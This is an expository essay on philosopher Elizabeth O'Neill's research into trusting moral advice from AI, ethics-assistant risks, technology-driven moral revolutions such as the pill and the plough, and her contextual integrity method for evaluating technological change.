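# Elizabeth O'Neill on how AI and other technologies change morality

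## The starting question: when to trust moral advice from an AI (2019–2022)

Elizabeth O'Neill is an assistant professor of philosophy at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. She studied history and biology at Brown University and received a doctorate in history and philosophy of science from the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's page *Elizabeth O'Neill* lists her fields as moral epistemology (whether and how anyone can know what is right), moral psychology, the philosophy of biology and applied ethics, with a particular interest in AI and privacy. Since 2019 she has studied how technologies affect people's moral beliefs, starting with the question of when, if ever, an individual should trust a moral judgement from an AI.

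O'Neill does much of this work within Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science gave it €17.9 million through the Gravitation scheme, which had never funded a philosophy project before, as the University of Twente reported in *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. The universities of Twente, Delft, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Wageningen and Leiden and the University Medical Center Utrecht take part, and their own contributions bring the budget to €27 million. It has more than 130 researchers, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Postdoc in Ethics of Technology*, an April 2026 advertisement for a post that O'Neill will help to supervise.

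The programme's introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023), defines social disruption as a change that stops important parts of society from carrying on as before and so produces disorder or upheaval. This differs from the business-school meaning of "disruptive", where a new product makes older companies obsolete. One of the book's cases is the mechanical ventilator. Once a machine could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, doctors faced patients with a beating heart and no responsiveness, and neither "alive" nor "dead" fitted them. A medical committee had to decide how to treat such patients, including whether surgeons could take their organs, and it proposed a new concept, brain death. The definition of disruption sets no threshold for how much upheaval is enough, so it is more useful for finding cases worth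 studying than for deciding whether a particular change counts as disruptive.

A moral norm is a shared standard of what people in a group must, may or must not do, for example that they should keep their promises. Many social rules are not obviously moral, such as those about how close to stand to someone in conversation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* puts alongside rules against theft and promise-breaking. O'Neill's survey, *Kinds of norms* (2017), argues against any single way of classifying norms, because different features of a norm matter for different purposes.

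Technomoral change is change in moral norms, beliefs, concepts or practices to which a technology contributes. For example, Danaher and Sætra observe in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) that a person with only a landline was unavailable when out of the house, whereas a person with a mobile phone who can't be reached is expected to explain why. They mean a change in what people believe and do, and they leave open whether anyone is in fact morally obliged to explain. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), which O'Neill co-wrote, treats technology as one cause among several even in moral revolutions, where a whole society's morality changes radically.

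Value alignment, finally, means making an AI system act according to human values. A music service that stops suggesting songs with misogynistic lyrics to a listener who objects to them is aligned with that listener in one small respect. Even small cases involve choosing how to interpret a value. In Eindhoven University of Technology's interview *Evaluating whether AI systems are ethical*, O'Neill gives the example of fairness, which computer scientists have turned into dozens of different measurable definitions, so somebody has to decide which one suits the case. Somebody also has to decide whose values count, and what to do if those values are bad.

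### The artificial ethicist

O'Neill ran a project on a version of that last problem from February 2019 to December 2022, funded by a Veni, a Dutch Research Council grant for early-career researchers. In Eindhoven University of Technology's project description, *The Artificial Ethicists*, she imagines an "artificial ethicist", an AI that has acquired concepts such as morality and obligation from huge datasets of human actions, reactions, judgements and theories. It can advise a person on whether to become a pacifist, or on how to balance courage and caution. It might base its advice on the person's own values or on the values it judges the person ought to have. Its advice would sometimes contradict its user even about fundamental values, and O'Neill thinks it unlikely that any human could understand all the arguments behind it.

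Should anyone defer to an artificial ethicist? To defer is to adopt a judgement because of its source, without seeing for oneself that it is right. People often defer to doctors and weather forecasters, mostly sensibly. O'Neill planned to begin with how an artificial ethicist would differ from a human who gives moral advice, since whatever makes it reasonable to rely on a wise friend may be missing in the machine.

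Her second step was to consider how to check whether the machine's judgements are reliable. A forecaster's predictions can be compared with the weather, but nobody can look up the moral facts in the same way, so the obvious check is to compare the machine's verdicts with one's own. But then every disagreement counts against the machine, and its advice could make a difference only where the two disagree. The alternative is to examine how it arrives at its verdicts. O'Neill had already argued for something similar in the human case. In *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?* (2015; abstract on PhilPeople), she holds that anyone assessing moral beliefs by their causes should start with the psychological processes that directly produce them. Remote causes such as evolution become relevant only when examining those processes doesn't show whether they are reliable. If nobody fully understands how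 a machine works, the same reasoning would make its remote causes relevant, meaning its training data and its makers, and these offer little reassurance that its judgements are reliable.

The last step was to ask whether a person could have reasons to decline the machine's advice even with good evidence that it is the better judge. A number of philosophers think it matters that people have, and can give, reasons for what they do, and a person who gives up meat purely because a machine said to can give no reason beyond the machine's advice. That could be grounds for declining moral advice, even though ignoring a doctor who knows better seems unreasonable.

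In the interview, O'Neill describes the artificial ethicist as a thought experiment with a practical purpose. Less advanced systems already influence who gets hired, paroled or granted government benefits, and in her view institutions introduced many of them without adequate evaluation. She suggests that strategies for judging the imagined adviser should also work for these systems. Some probably do, but the analogy is imperfect. One can at least partly check a parole system's predictions against what released prisoners go on to do, while no comparable outcome settles whether someone ought to be a vegetarian. O'Neill asks when people *should* trust such advice. Finding out when they actually do requires experiments, and the University of Kent's *Trust in Moral Machines*, a five-year project that began in 2024, studies that question.

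### Help by the user's own standards

In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, a handbook chapter partly funded by the Veni grant, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) discuss a much more modest kind of machine. They define an artificial ethics assistant as an AI system that people design and use to improve human moral thinking. They consider only individuals who want to improve themselves, chiefly in what they buy and consume, and they judge improvement by each individual's own values. They offer no theory of which values are moral, and count a value as moral if the person regards it as moral.

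The restriction to people's own values avoids having to choose between rival ideas of moral improvement. One person may think that becoming better means becoming more compassionate, while another thinks it means becoming more loyal to family or country. A tool built on either view would impose that view on people who hold the other. In a note, O'Neill and colleagues call this one of the biggest hazards of moral improvement by technology.

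Their running example is Flora, who is at lunch with friends when the conversation turns to climate change and animal welfare. When the waiter arrives, she has to choose between local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon, and a vegan quinoa dish. She can go wrong at three different points.

She may fail to do what she already thinks is right. Suppose she has concluded that she ought to be a vegetarian, but she orders the roast beef because it smells delicious. An assistant might filter meat dishes out of the menu, or help her plan ahead by finding a neighbourhood where living as a vegetarian is easier. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen have proposed a "moral organizer" that alerts people to goals they have not yet met.

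The problem may instead be her judgement. In the example, she wrongly believes that the local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than the imported salmon, and she has no idea whether fish feel pain. She also sympathises more with cows than with chickens, which on reflection she regards as a bias. O'Neill and colleagues concentrate on problems like these, where someone has the values but misapplies them. An assistant could supply the missing facts, remind her of considerations that she normally cares about, or warn her that she is deciding while tired or stressed. Much of the help could also come in advance. For instance, training in how to recognise what others feel would make her better at such decisions even without the assistant.

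The third possibility is that Flora's values are mistaken. She has always assumed that ecosystems matter only for their usefulness and has ranked human welfare far above animal welfare, but after listening to her friends she is no longer sure. An assistant might lay out arguments on each side that start from premises she accepts, or report what people who share most of her other moral views think about eating meat. It might also find patterns in her past judgements and show her the principles she has apparently been following, so that she can consider whether she endorses them.

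All of this requires the system to have some information about what Flora values. It could get this from questionnaires, her choices, the choices of people who resemble her, or her corrections to its recommendations. The chapter came out in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, and the closest thing to a feasible product its authors could see was a recommender system like the ones streaming services use, with moral preferences added. No system at the time let users tailor recommendations to their moral values in any detail.

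### What could go wrong

Tailored advice creates a privacy risk. To advise Flora by her own values, the assistant needs a detailed record of them, perhaps including patterns she is unaware of. O'Neill and colleagues imagine that others would like to see this record, such as a landlord who wonders whether a tenant respects property, a parent checking up on a babysitter, divorce lawyers, the police, blackmailers, or a government looking for dissidents. People who never use an assistant are also at risk, because anyone who learns which moral views tend to go with which other traits can use those traits to guess a non-user's views. Until now, people could learn one another's values only piecemeal, from conduct, rumour and what others chose to disclose. O'Neill and colleagues mention new laws, new social norms and technical remedies as possible protections. One such remedy is federated learning,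 which trains a shared system without gathering everyone's data in one place. They advise people to be wary of highly personalised assistants until such protections exist.

The assistant may also serve values other than Flora's. Somebody else decided what information it presents and in what order, and order alone can affect how people reason. A company with an agenda could steer her deliberately. Even if she takes an active part and can reject any suggestion or stop altogether, O'Neill and colleagues doubt that she could ever adequately confirm that the assistant is bringing her decisions into line with her own values. This doubt seems right for subtle influence but is less convincing for gross failures, since a committed vegetarian would soon notice if the assistant kept recommending beef.

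Their remaining main worry is again about deference. Suppose Flora visits her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken, and that by Flora's own values the best thing is to eat it. The assistant recommends eating it, and she does so only for that reason. She has not noticed that her grandmother's effort deserves appreciation, or that accepting the dish would convey respect. O'Neill and colleagues take from the philosopher Philip Nickel the view that acting morally requires understanding the moral claim one acts on, so Flora's action may not be a moral one. She will also be no better prepared for the next family dinner. Deferring to another person can sometimes be acceptable, but we can hold a person accountable for bad advice, and it is doubtful that we could hold a machine accountable in the same sense.

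The strength of this objection depends on what comes with the advice. O'Neill and colleagues stress that the computations behind a machine's recommendation are probably too complex for anyone to understand. But Flora needs a good reason to eat the chicken, which she can have without knowing how the machine reached its recommendation. If the assistant points out her grandmother's feelings and she sees why they matter, she decides for a reason of her own, and O'Neill and colleagues accept that she would then no longer depend on the advice itself. The system's opacity matters most when the user cannot follow the argument either, which O'Neill assumed from the start in describing the artificial ethicist.

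The chapter also collects worries from the older debate about using drugs and other biomedical means to make people more moral. People whose assistant constantly points out that they fall short of their principles may respond by lowering those principles. For example, a strict utilitarian who is told to give half of her income to charity might decide that utilitarianism is too demanding. Users might lose the ability to make moral decisions unaided, though this is less of a danger with advance training than with advice at the moment of decision. They might also talk less with other people about right and wrong. If millions use similar systems, their opinions might converge, or they might split into hostile camps. There may even be something wrong with needing a prompt to think of one's grandmother. The authors support these worries with imagined cases, not experiments, and they call the loss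 of moral skill an empirical question. They still want good evidence that this loss will not happen before anyone releases the technology, and they regard their three main risks as "rather serious obstacles".

O'Neill and colleagues distinguish "individual value alignment", where a system brings a person's judgements and decisions closer to that person's core values, from "moral improvement", where those judgements and decisions become morally better. Alignment tends to bring improvement for someone whose values are roughly sound, but someone whose values are thoroughly misguided may become worse by following them more faithfully. This is the deepest difficulty, and O'Neill and colleagues set it aside by considering only individual value alignment.

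That leaves Flora's third kind of trouble unresolved. If she stops ranking human welfare so far above animal welfare, the change is a lapse by her old values and a correction by her new ones, and "her own values" could mean either. Sometimes a commitment she held all along can settle the question. If she cares about consistency and can find no difference between a cow's suffering and a dog's that would justify treating them differently, her own standards give her a reason to change. But she could become consistent just as well by caring less about dogs. Once the change reaches the values by which she judges everything else, an assistant that uses her values as its standard can detect that they have changed but has no basis for judging whether they have improved.

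## How technology changes a society's morality: the 2022 case studies

Flora's doubts about eating animals are one person's change of mind. In 2022 O'Neill co-wrote two papers about changes in the moral standards of whole societies. The first surveys the previous twenty years of philosophical writing on moral revolutions. Michael Klenk of Delft University of Technology wrote a partial draft, which O'Neill revised and expanded.

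Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues report in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* that nearly all scholars who write on the subject take a moral revolution to be a change in a group, though not every member has to change. Nearly all also think the change must be radical, but they disagree about what that means. For the philosopher Robert Baker, it means that people come to deplore something they once accepted or admired, or the reverse. Others look for a change in fundamental beliefs, such as beliefs about justice or about which beings matter morally. Several add that neither new attitudes nor new behaviour is enough alone.

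Scholars agree less about how quickly a revolution must happen. Kwame Anthony Appiah, who has written about the end of duelling in Britain and of foot-binding in China, defines a revolution as "a large change in a small time". Baker and Nigel Pleasants think a revolution can take generations. Klenk and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement may be only apparent, since people can argue about a practice for a long time and then abandon it quickly.

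Another dispute is about whether a moral revolution must be intended. Baker reserves the word "revolution" for changes that dissidents set out to bring about, and he calls unplanned transformations "drift". Cecilie Eriksen, a co-author of both 2022 papers, counts unintended changes as revolutions too. The choice of definition matters for studying technology because people often adopt a tool with no moral aim. On Baker's definition, much of the moral change that technology causes would not be revolutionary, however large.

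Many of these philosophers borrow from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until results that don't fit it cause a crisis and a new paradigm replaces it. Parsons applied this account to morality in 1974, and Palmer and Schagrin objected in 1978 that morality has no real counterpart to this sequence. Pleasants replies that everyday moral practice can serve as the paradigm. Klenk and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify how much people must agree before they share a paradigm.

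The survey also notes that these philosophers say little about technology. Baker is a partial exception, since he argues that the stethoscope and the microscope helped to turn Americans against abortion in the nineteenth century. In the second paper, "Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs", Hopster and colleagues try to fill this gap by describing four cases and drawing from them five roles that technology can play. O'Neill drafted the first version of the section on the five roles, and Klenk contributed substantially to it. Other members of the group drafted the cases, and all nine authors edited the whole paper.

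They call a moral revolution "technomoral" when technology plays a noteworthy role in it, and they leave aside whether the change is progress. Because they chose cases in which technology already seemed to matter, the cases can show how a technology might contribute to moral change, but not how often it does or how its influence compares with that of law, religion or activism.

### New actions: the pill

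An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or likely for a particular person in a particular setting. For example, duelling is an affordance of a sword for someone who has learned to fence, but hardly for anyone else. The contraceptive pill, which became available in the early 1960s, let women have sex with little risk of pregnancy.

When technology gives people new options, it can weaken the reasons behind an old norm. The rule against sex outside marriage rested partly on the risk of pregnancy, and this reason weakened when couples could reliably avoid pregnancy. The same change may have weakened the argument that homosexuality is wrong because sex is legitimate only if it could produce children, since heterosexual couples now routinely had sex without that possibility.

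The figures fit this story. Hopster and colleagues cite survey research in which the share of Americans who said premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s. The number of people worldwide using some form of contraception, including condoms and sterilisation, rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. But the American figures start roughly a decade after the pill arrived, so they don't cover opinion before it. Individualism and women's employment were also increasing, and historians describe an earlier sexual revolution in the 1920s. Hopster and colleagues claim only that the change would have been difficult without contraceptives. They don't compare places that got the pill earlier with places that got it later, which would be a stronger test.

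### Payoffs: meat substitutes

Technology can also make an existing option less or more burdensome. A payoff structure is the benefits and drawbacks of the options open to a person, judged by that person's own values. The benefits can include honour or animal welfare as well as money.

Meat is the only one of the paper's four cases that is still unfolding. Concern for animals has grown in Western countries, and in a 2015 Gallup poll nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Many people apparently care about animals, but not enough to give up meat.

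An invented example shows how a meat substitute could change what people do without changing their values. Suppose someone values sparing animals at 4, but giving up meat would mean losing 7 in pleasure and convenience. The net result of giving it up is 4 − 7 = −3, so they keep eating meat. If a good substitute reduces the loss to 2, the net result becomes 4 − 2 = 2, and they switch.

By the standard of several philosophers in the survey, this is not yet a moral revolution, because only behaviour has changed. But reducing the burden of giving up meat can change beliefs as well. Someone who would lose a lot by concluding that eating meat is wrong has a motive to avoid the question, discount the evidence, or regard factory farming as natural and inevitable. That motive weakens as the burden falls. Suppose that the person in the example, having switched, is now willing to watch footage from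 a factory farm and comes to value sparing animals at 8. If the substitute then disappeared and the burden rose back to 7, giving up meat would still be worth it, since 8 − 7 = 1, so the moral change would no longer depend on the technology that started it.

Pleasants similarly claims that arguments against slavery became effective partly because wage labour offered a workable alternative. For meat, such a change is still only a forecast. Vegetarian food has long been available, but most meat-eaters have not switched, which Hopster and colleagues attribute partly to its taste and texture. Beliefs also might not follow behaviour, because people who switch to a cheap and tasty substitute never have to decide whether killing animals is wrong.

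### An unsettled norm: duelling pistols

In early modern Europe, a gentleman accused of theft or dishonesty might have to fight a duel to protect his honour. The custom had died out in Britain by the middle of the nineteenth century. Appiah explains this partly by class. The aristocracy was losing status, and businessmen and tradesmen had started to duel too, so duelling no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Newspapers and cartoonists mocked it, and eventually it looked vulgar.

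Hopster and colleagues add the change of weapon to this explanation. Until the eighteenth century, duellists mostly used swords, which aristocrats owned and had trained with since boyhood. Pistols were easier for people outside the aristocracy to get and took much less skill to use. The middle class could now duel too, which undermined the exclusiveness that had made duelling valuable to aristocrats.

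Pistols also made duels less deadly at first, because they were very inaccurate. As pistols improved, duellists discouraged rifled barrels and sights and stood further apart. They often agreed to stop after a fixed number of shots, and a man could show courage by standing his opponent's fire and then shooting into the air. If danger had put people off duelling, these practices should have helped it survive. Hopster and colleagues therefore look for the cause of its decline in its social standing.

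The class explanation is the weakest part of the argument. Much of the paper's information about pistols comes from the historian Robert Shoemaker, who rejects that explanation. Shoemaker compared duels in London in 1660–1724 and 1775–1800 and found that the vast majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the share of other men rose. In his view, duelling declined because people came to expect gentlemen to be gentler and more self-controlled, and because men could defend their reputations in court or through newspaper statements instead. Hopster and colleagues report this disagreement in a note and side with Appiah.

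Shoemaker's data don't settle the matter, because they stop in 1800, decades before duelling ended, and even a few duelling tradesmen might have been enough to make the custom look ridiculous. But Hopster and colleagues give no direct evidence that aristocrats stopped duelling because men of lower rank had started, so their account remains a plausible conjecture. If Shoemaker is right, technology may still have helped end duelling by changing the payoffs, since newspapers gave an insulted man a safer way to respond.

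The claim that technology can destabilise an entrenched norm doesn't depend on this one example. The evidence is much firmer for the mechanical ventilator, which unsettled the rules about death. A norm can also collapse without a clear successor, which Hopster and colleagues would call a disruption but not yet a revolution.

### A moral niche: the plough

The plough is a case of technology sustaining norms. A technomoral niche is an environment, shaped partly by technology, in which some moral norms spread and last more easily than others. The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that ploughing created such a niche for unequal gender norms. Men and women can share farming with hoes and digging sticks fairly evenly. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after children, and it reduces the need for weeding, which women often did. In plough societies, men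 therefore tended to work in the fields and women at home, and people came to see this arrangement as proper.

Hopster and colleagues give three reasons why such norms would last. Where people plough, dividing the work this way produces more food, so norms that support the division are more likely to survive and spread. Children copy adults they see as similar to themselves. Men also gain economic power, which they can use to shape customs and institutions in their own favour.

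In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested Boserup's idea. They used a database that records whether each of 1,265 ethnic groups used the plough before industrialisation. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population has plough-using ancestors. They then compared countries, allowing for differences in income, climate, farmland, domestic animals, and historical political and economic development.

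Women's participation in the labour force averaged 51% across countries in 2000. It was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in an otherwise similar country where nobody's had. The share of firms with a woman among the owners was about 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower. These gaps are sizeable, but ancestral plough use accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries in women's labour-force participation.

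Alesina and colleagues found a weaker pattern when they compared districts within the same country. People in districts with more plough ancestry were still more likely to agree that men have more right to scarce jobs. But women there were about as likely to work as women elsewhere, possibly because a district is only a rough guide to a person's ancestry. Census data from eight countries, which record each woman's own ethnic group, showed an average gap of 4 points in women's employment, with no detectable gap in Mongolia or the Philippines.

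The causation could also run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home were more likely to take up the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in which crops the land suits. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and a society's attitude to women doesn't affect which of them its soil and climate suit. If the land affects gender roles only through the plough, these differences can be used to estimate the plough's own effect. By this estimate, the gap in labour-force participation was even larger, at about 22 points.

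That assumption is doubtful for women's employment. Land suited to sorghum and millet hardly predicted whether people had used the plough, but it strongly predicted that more women work today. The kind of land therefore probably affects women's work in some other way too, which makes the 22-point figure less trustworthy than the direction of the effect.

Daughters of immigrants to the United States grew up under American laws and in the American job market, but those whose fathers came from countries with a plough tradition were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Among married women, the gap was about 9 points. This suggests that families pass the norms on. It also suggests that the niche explains how the norms took hold better than why they persist, since these women don't live in a plough-based economy.

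It is unclear whether the plough caused a revolution because, as Hopster and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the norms were beforehand. The people who took up ploughing may have been fairly egalitarian foragers, or herders whose norms were already unequal. The evidence shows that plough societies and hoe societies ended up with different norms, but not how much either changed. Hopster and colleagues call this a divergence of paradigms. Baker would not count it as a revolution, since no dissidents campaigned for it, and neither would Appiah, since it was not quick.

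### Empowerment and repression

Dissidents helped bring about the pill. Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League, later Planned Parenthood, in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped to pay for the hormone research that produced the pill. Campaigners supported its invention because they wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without the risk of pregnancy. Their moral aims influenced the technology, which then influenced morality. If contraception also helped to make homosexuality more acceptable, some of its effects went beyond those aims.

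The same device can serve opposite sides. Livestock farms use cameras and sensors to police their premises, which helps keep animal suffering out of public view, while activists use hidden cameras to expose it. Predicting a camera's moral effect therefore requires knowing who can use it and who can stop others from using it, as well as what it can do.

This role overlaps with the other four. An activist's camera is a tool of empowerment, but it changes minds by showing viewers something they hadn't seen. The pill likewise empowered women by making a new action possible for them. The category is useful mainly because it draws attention to people's purposes, which the other roles leave out.

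### A second list

A year later Danaher and Sætra published their own list of six mechanisms. Two of them, adding options and changing the costs of decisions, closely match the first two roles in the 2022 paper. Danaher and Sætra put contraception under costs because it cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%, while Hopster and colleagues use it as an example of new actions. Both classifications are reasonable, since a large enough fall in risk makes an old option practically new.

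Three of the other mechanisms concern relationships, which the five roles mostly don't cover. Technology can create new relationships (with distant people or, more controversially, with robots), change what people expect of one another, and shift the balance of power between them. The sociologist Stephen Barley found an example of a shift in power in American car sales. Customers in a showroom used to have little information about prices and found it hard to walk away, and salespeople lied to them and pressured them. Once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, salespeople became more honest. This doesn't fit well under empowerment as Hopster and colleagues describe it, with activists using technology to advance a cause, because nobody had campaigned for the change.

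The sixth mechanism is a change in how people perceive a situation. Ultrasound, for instance, presents a fetus to its parents as a separate being and a possible patient. Hopster and colleagues describe the same kind of effect in their discussion of farm footage, but they don't list it as a separate role.

Danaher and Sætra have no separate category for what happens to norms themselves over time. Nothing on their list corresponds directly to a custom losing the support it depended on, as duelling may have done, or to an environment that favours one set of norms for centuries. They do discuss knock-on effects, and in one of their examples contraception may have reduced the stigma of unplanned pregnancy. Contraception made sex before marriage more acceptable, some of the couples who then had it conceived anyway, and births outside marriage became less shameful as they became more common.

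Both lists are more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting what will happen. Danaher and Sætra give two opposite accounts of the washing machine. In one, it freed women from housework and led people to expect them to have careers. In the other, it raised the standard of cleanliness, so women did as much housework as before or more. Danaher and Sætra don't choose between the accounts, and doing so would take evidence about what people did with the time the machine saved, which their taxonomy doesn't provide.

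## Whether a moral change is an improvement (2022–2025)

Hopster and colleagues deliberately left open whether the changes in their four cases were for the better. Ibo van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, found that philosophers had written a good deal about how technology changes norms and values but had not developed a way to judge the changes. Some had warned against judging new technologies only by today's morality but had not said what to use instead. Van de Poel was responding to a method for making such judgements that O'Neill had proposed in 2022.

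### Two meanings of "moral progress"

The philosopher Federico Bina distinguishes two senses of "moral progress". The first is any change that is welcome from a moral point of view, whatever caused it. The second is an improvement in people's moral beliefs, norms, feelings or reasoning. If fewer people die in shootings because surgeons have become better at treating gunshot wounds, that is progress only in the first sense. It would be progress in the second sense if fewer died because people had become less willing to shoot one another.

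Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who first emphasised the distinction, regard the second kind as the more genuine. Hanno Sauer considers the distinction useless, and Bina thinks its defenders have not adequately explained why it matters. The distinction seems useful for thinking about technology, because a device can improve what happens without improving anyone's morality, and the benefit may disappear with the device.

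The contraceptive pill had both social and moral effects. Van de Poel and colleagues recount that the number of women studying law and medicine rose steeply soon after unmarried women could get the pill. People also began to marry later, including those who didn't use it. Anyone who values women's independence can welcome this, but more women in medical school is not in itself a change in morality, whereas the growing acceptance of sex before marriage is. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, counts that acceptance as an improvement because people stopped condemning something that was never wrong, but someone who believes that sex belongs in marriage would call it a decline.

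Tiribelli also holds that a change is moral progress only if it depends on people exercising their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning. People used moral reasoning if they realised that the rule against premarital sex had rested on the risk of pregnancy and dropped it when the risk fell, but not if they just went along with friends. Surveys that ask whether premarital sex is wrong can't be used to tell these two groups apart.

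Meat substitutes could bring the first kind of progress without the second, if people switch for taste or price but care no more about animals than before. The second kind can also come without the first. Western attitudes to animals may have improved in recent decades even though meat production kept rising.

Tiribelli worries that some technologies make the second kind of progress harder. Algorithms that show people mostly views like their own reduce their contact with unfamiliar moral ideas, and Tiribelli considers this contact necessary for critical moral reasoning across a society. A system could therefore do some good now but make later moral mistakes harder to correct.

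Neither meaning of progress provides a standard for what is better. Bina's standard is agency, people's ability to decide and act for themselves. On this view, equality and well-being are valuable only when they increase agency. The pill does well by this standard, but meat substitutes do so less clearly, since their main benefit to animals is less suffering. O'Neill starts with what the people in a society already care about, rather than choosing a single value in advance.

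### General contextual integrity

O'Neill set out her method in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022). It extends the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that a flow of personal information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum lists five features of such flows: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer. A doctor who sends a patient's test results to a specialist usually acts within the norms of medicine. If the doctor sends the same results to the patient's employer, only the recipient is different, but the patient has a serious complaint.

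Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, explains that privacy assessments of this kind have two stages. First, the evaluator compares the new flow of information with established norms. A departure from those norms is a provisional violation of contextual integrity, but it may still be acceptable. The evaluator then considers whether the new practice promotes the values of the setting, such as curing illness in medicine.

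O'Neill broadens this to all the norms and practices of a setting, including those unrelated to information, and to everything people value, not only privacy. On her definition, a setting has integrity to the extent that its characteristic norms and practices advance the shared ends of the people in it. "Ends" is her term for whatever a person values or wants. A setting can be as small as a school or as large as a society.

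To assess a new technology, the evaluator first works out which established norms it would probably disrupt, including norms that hold across several settings. The evaluator then considers how the technology would affect people's individual ends, and then their shared ends. Disrupting a norm that helped people achieve their shared ends is a genuine violation, but losing one that hindered them may increase the integrity of the setting. Finally, the evaluator decides whether to accept those shared ends, and can appeal to other ethical principles before reaching a verdict.

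Throughout, O'Neill recommends some caution about changing old norms that nobody fully understands. She appeals to "Chesterton's fence", the advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it up. A norm may do something useful that people notice only after the norm is gone.

### An example: artificial wombs

O'Neill illustrates the method with artificial wombs that could replace the whole nine months of pregnancy. Few human practices are as old as pregnancy, so the evaluator should begin very cautiously. The technology would disrupt norms, such as the idea that women have a special role in raising children. People might also lose something they value, the bond that can form between parent and child during pregnancy.

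The evaluator then considers individuals. A woman for whom pregnancy would be dangerous might want the technology very much, while another might be sad to miss carrying her child. Next, the evaluator considers the society's shared ends. O'Neill imagines a society that cares about equality and, even more, about the health of parents and infants. She supposes that the norm about women's special role hinders equality, that parents and children can bond in other ways, and that artificial wombs would make both much healthier. An evaluator who accepts these ends could conclude that the technology increases the society's integrity, even though it disrupts an ancient practice.

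This result depends heavily on O'Neill's assumptions. If employers instead refused leave to women who choose to be pregnant, the technology would frustrate some women's ends and might reduce equality, so the evaluator could oppose it or approve it only together with a law protecting leave. The method is good at identifying which facts matter, but it is less helpful when the facts are known and the ends conflict, because it has no rule for weighing better health against a weaker bond.

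### Van de Poel's objections

Van de Poel, who works in the same research programme as O'Neill, considers the method an important contribution but doubts that it can detect every moral problem. A coal-fired power station can do great environmental damage without disrupting any established norm, because many norms developed before environmental damage was a major issue. Technology can also strengthen an unfair balance of power while everyone follows the existing rules.

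These objections apply most directly to the original method for privacy. In the version that PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* describes, an evaluator who finds that a flow of information conforms to existing norms stops there, while O'Neill's evaluator continues. In *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), O'Neill imagines a society that prizes industry and wealth but places no value on nature. An outsider or a dissenter there might find no violation of contextual integrity, but could still object at the last step that nature has value in itself.

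That answer keeps the procedure from approving coal automatically, but the objection to coal comes entirely from the evaluator's own ethics. She could have reached it without the earlier steps, and would not have reached it at all if she shared her society's indifference to nature. O'Neill accepts that contextual integrity alone doesn't identify such cases. O'Neill could have given a stronger answer for climate change. Floods and failed harvests destroy wealth, which even this society values, so an evaluator who knew about them would object when considering shared ends.

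In cases of unfair power, O'Neill points out that the evaluator also looks at effects on individual and shared ends. The society's norms may have served those ends badly all along, which would be a reason to adopt more equal norms as well as to criticise the technology. This works when people can see that the arrangement harms them, but less well when the disadvantaged have come to accept it, as women in plough societies may have accepted that their place was at home. A technology that reinforced the arrangement could then serve an end that nearly everyone shared, and the evaluator would again have to reject that end on other grounds.

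Van de Poel's remaining example is social media, which mix friendship, work and public debate so that people are unsure which norms apply. O'Neill replies that the evaluator can treat the whole society as one setting. If the mixing frustrates people's shared ends, the integrity of the society has fallen. This identifies the problem, but Van de Poel suspects that social media need new norms, and the procedure doesn't show what those should be.

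### Is the method too conservative?

Van de Poel also objects that O'Neill's method protects existing norms too much. Some norms last because they suit the powerful, and with a new problem like climate change, the greater danger may be that norms change too slowly.

O'Neill replies that her method is conservative in only two ways. It advises care with deeply rooted norms, especially poorly understood ones, and it has evaluators judge by ends they hold. She argues that the second is part of rational decision-making and gives nobody a reason to return to old values. She also thinks people usually have reason to look for improvements. Anyone who wished women didn't die in childbirth has always had a reason to look for ways to prevent it, even during the millennia when little would have helped.

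O'Neill recommends more caution in changing older norms and less in changing those whose purpose people understand well. Some things that seem traditional, such as the nuclear family and planting a field with a single crop, are fairly recent. But changing something new can also require caution. So many practices now depend on the internet, for example, that a careless change to it could do a lot of damage. In response to van de Poel, O'Neill adds that the presumption in favour of old norms weakens as people's circumstances change.

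The addition largely answers the objection about climate change, since rapid warming is a clear case of changed circumstances. The objection about power is harder to answer. O'Neill treats the age of a norm as initial evidence that it serves important shared ends and that people have dealt with its worst side effects. But a norm that benefits a ruling group can also last for centuries because the group can enforce it. Age is better evidence when the people burdened by a norm have had some power to change it.

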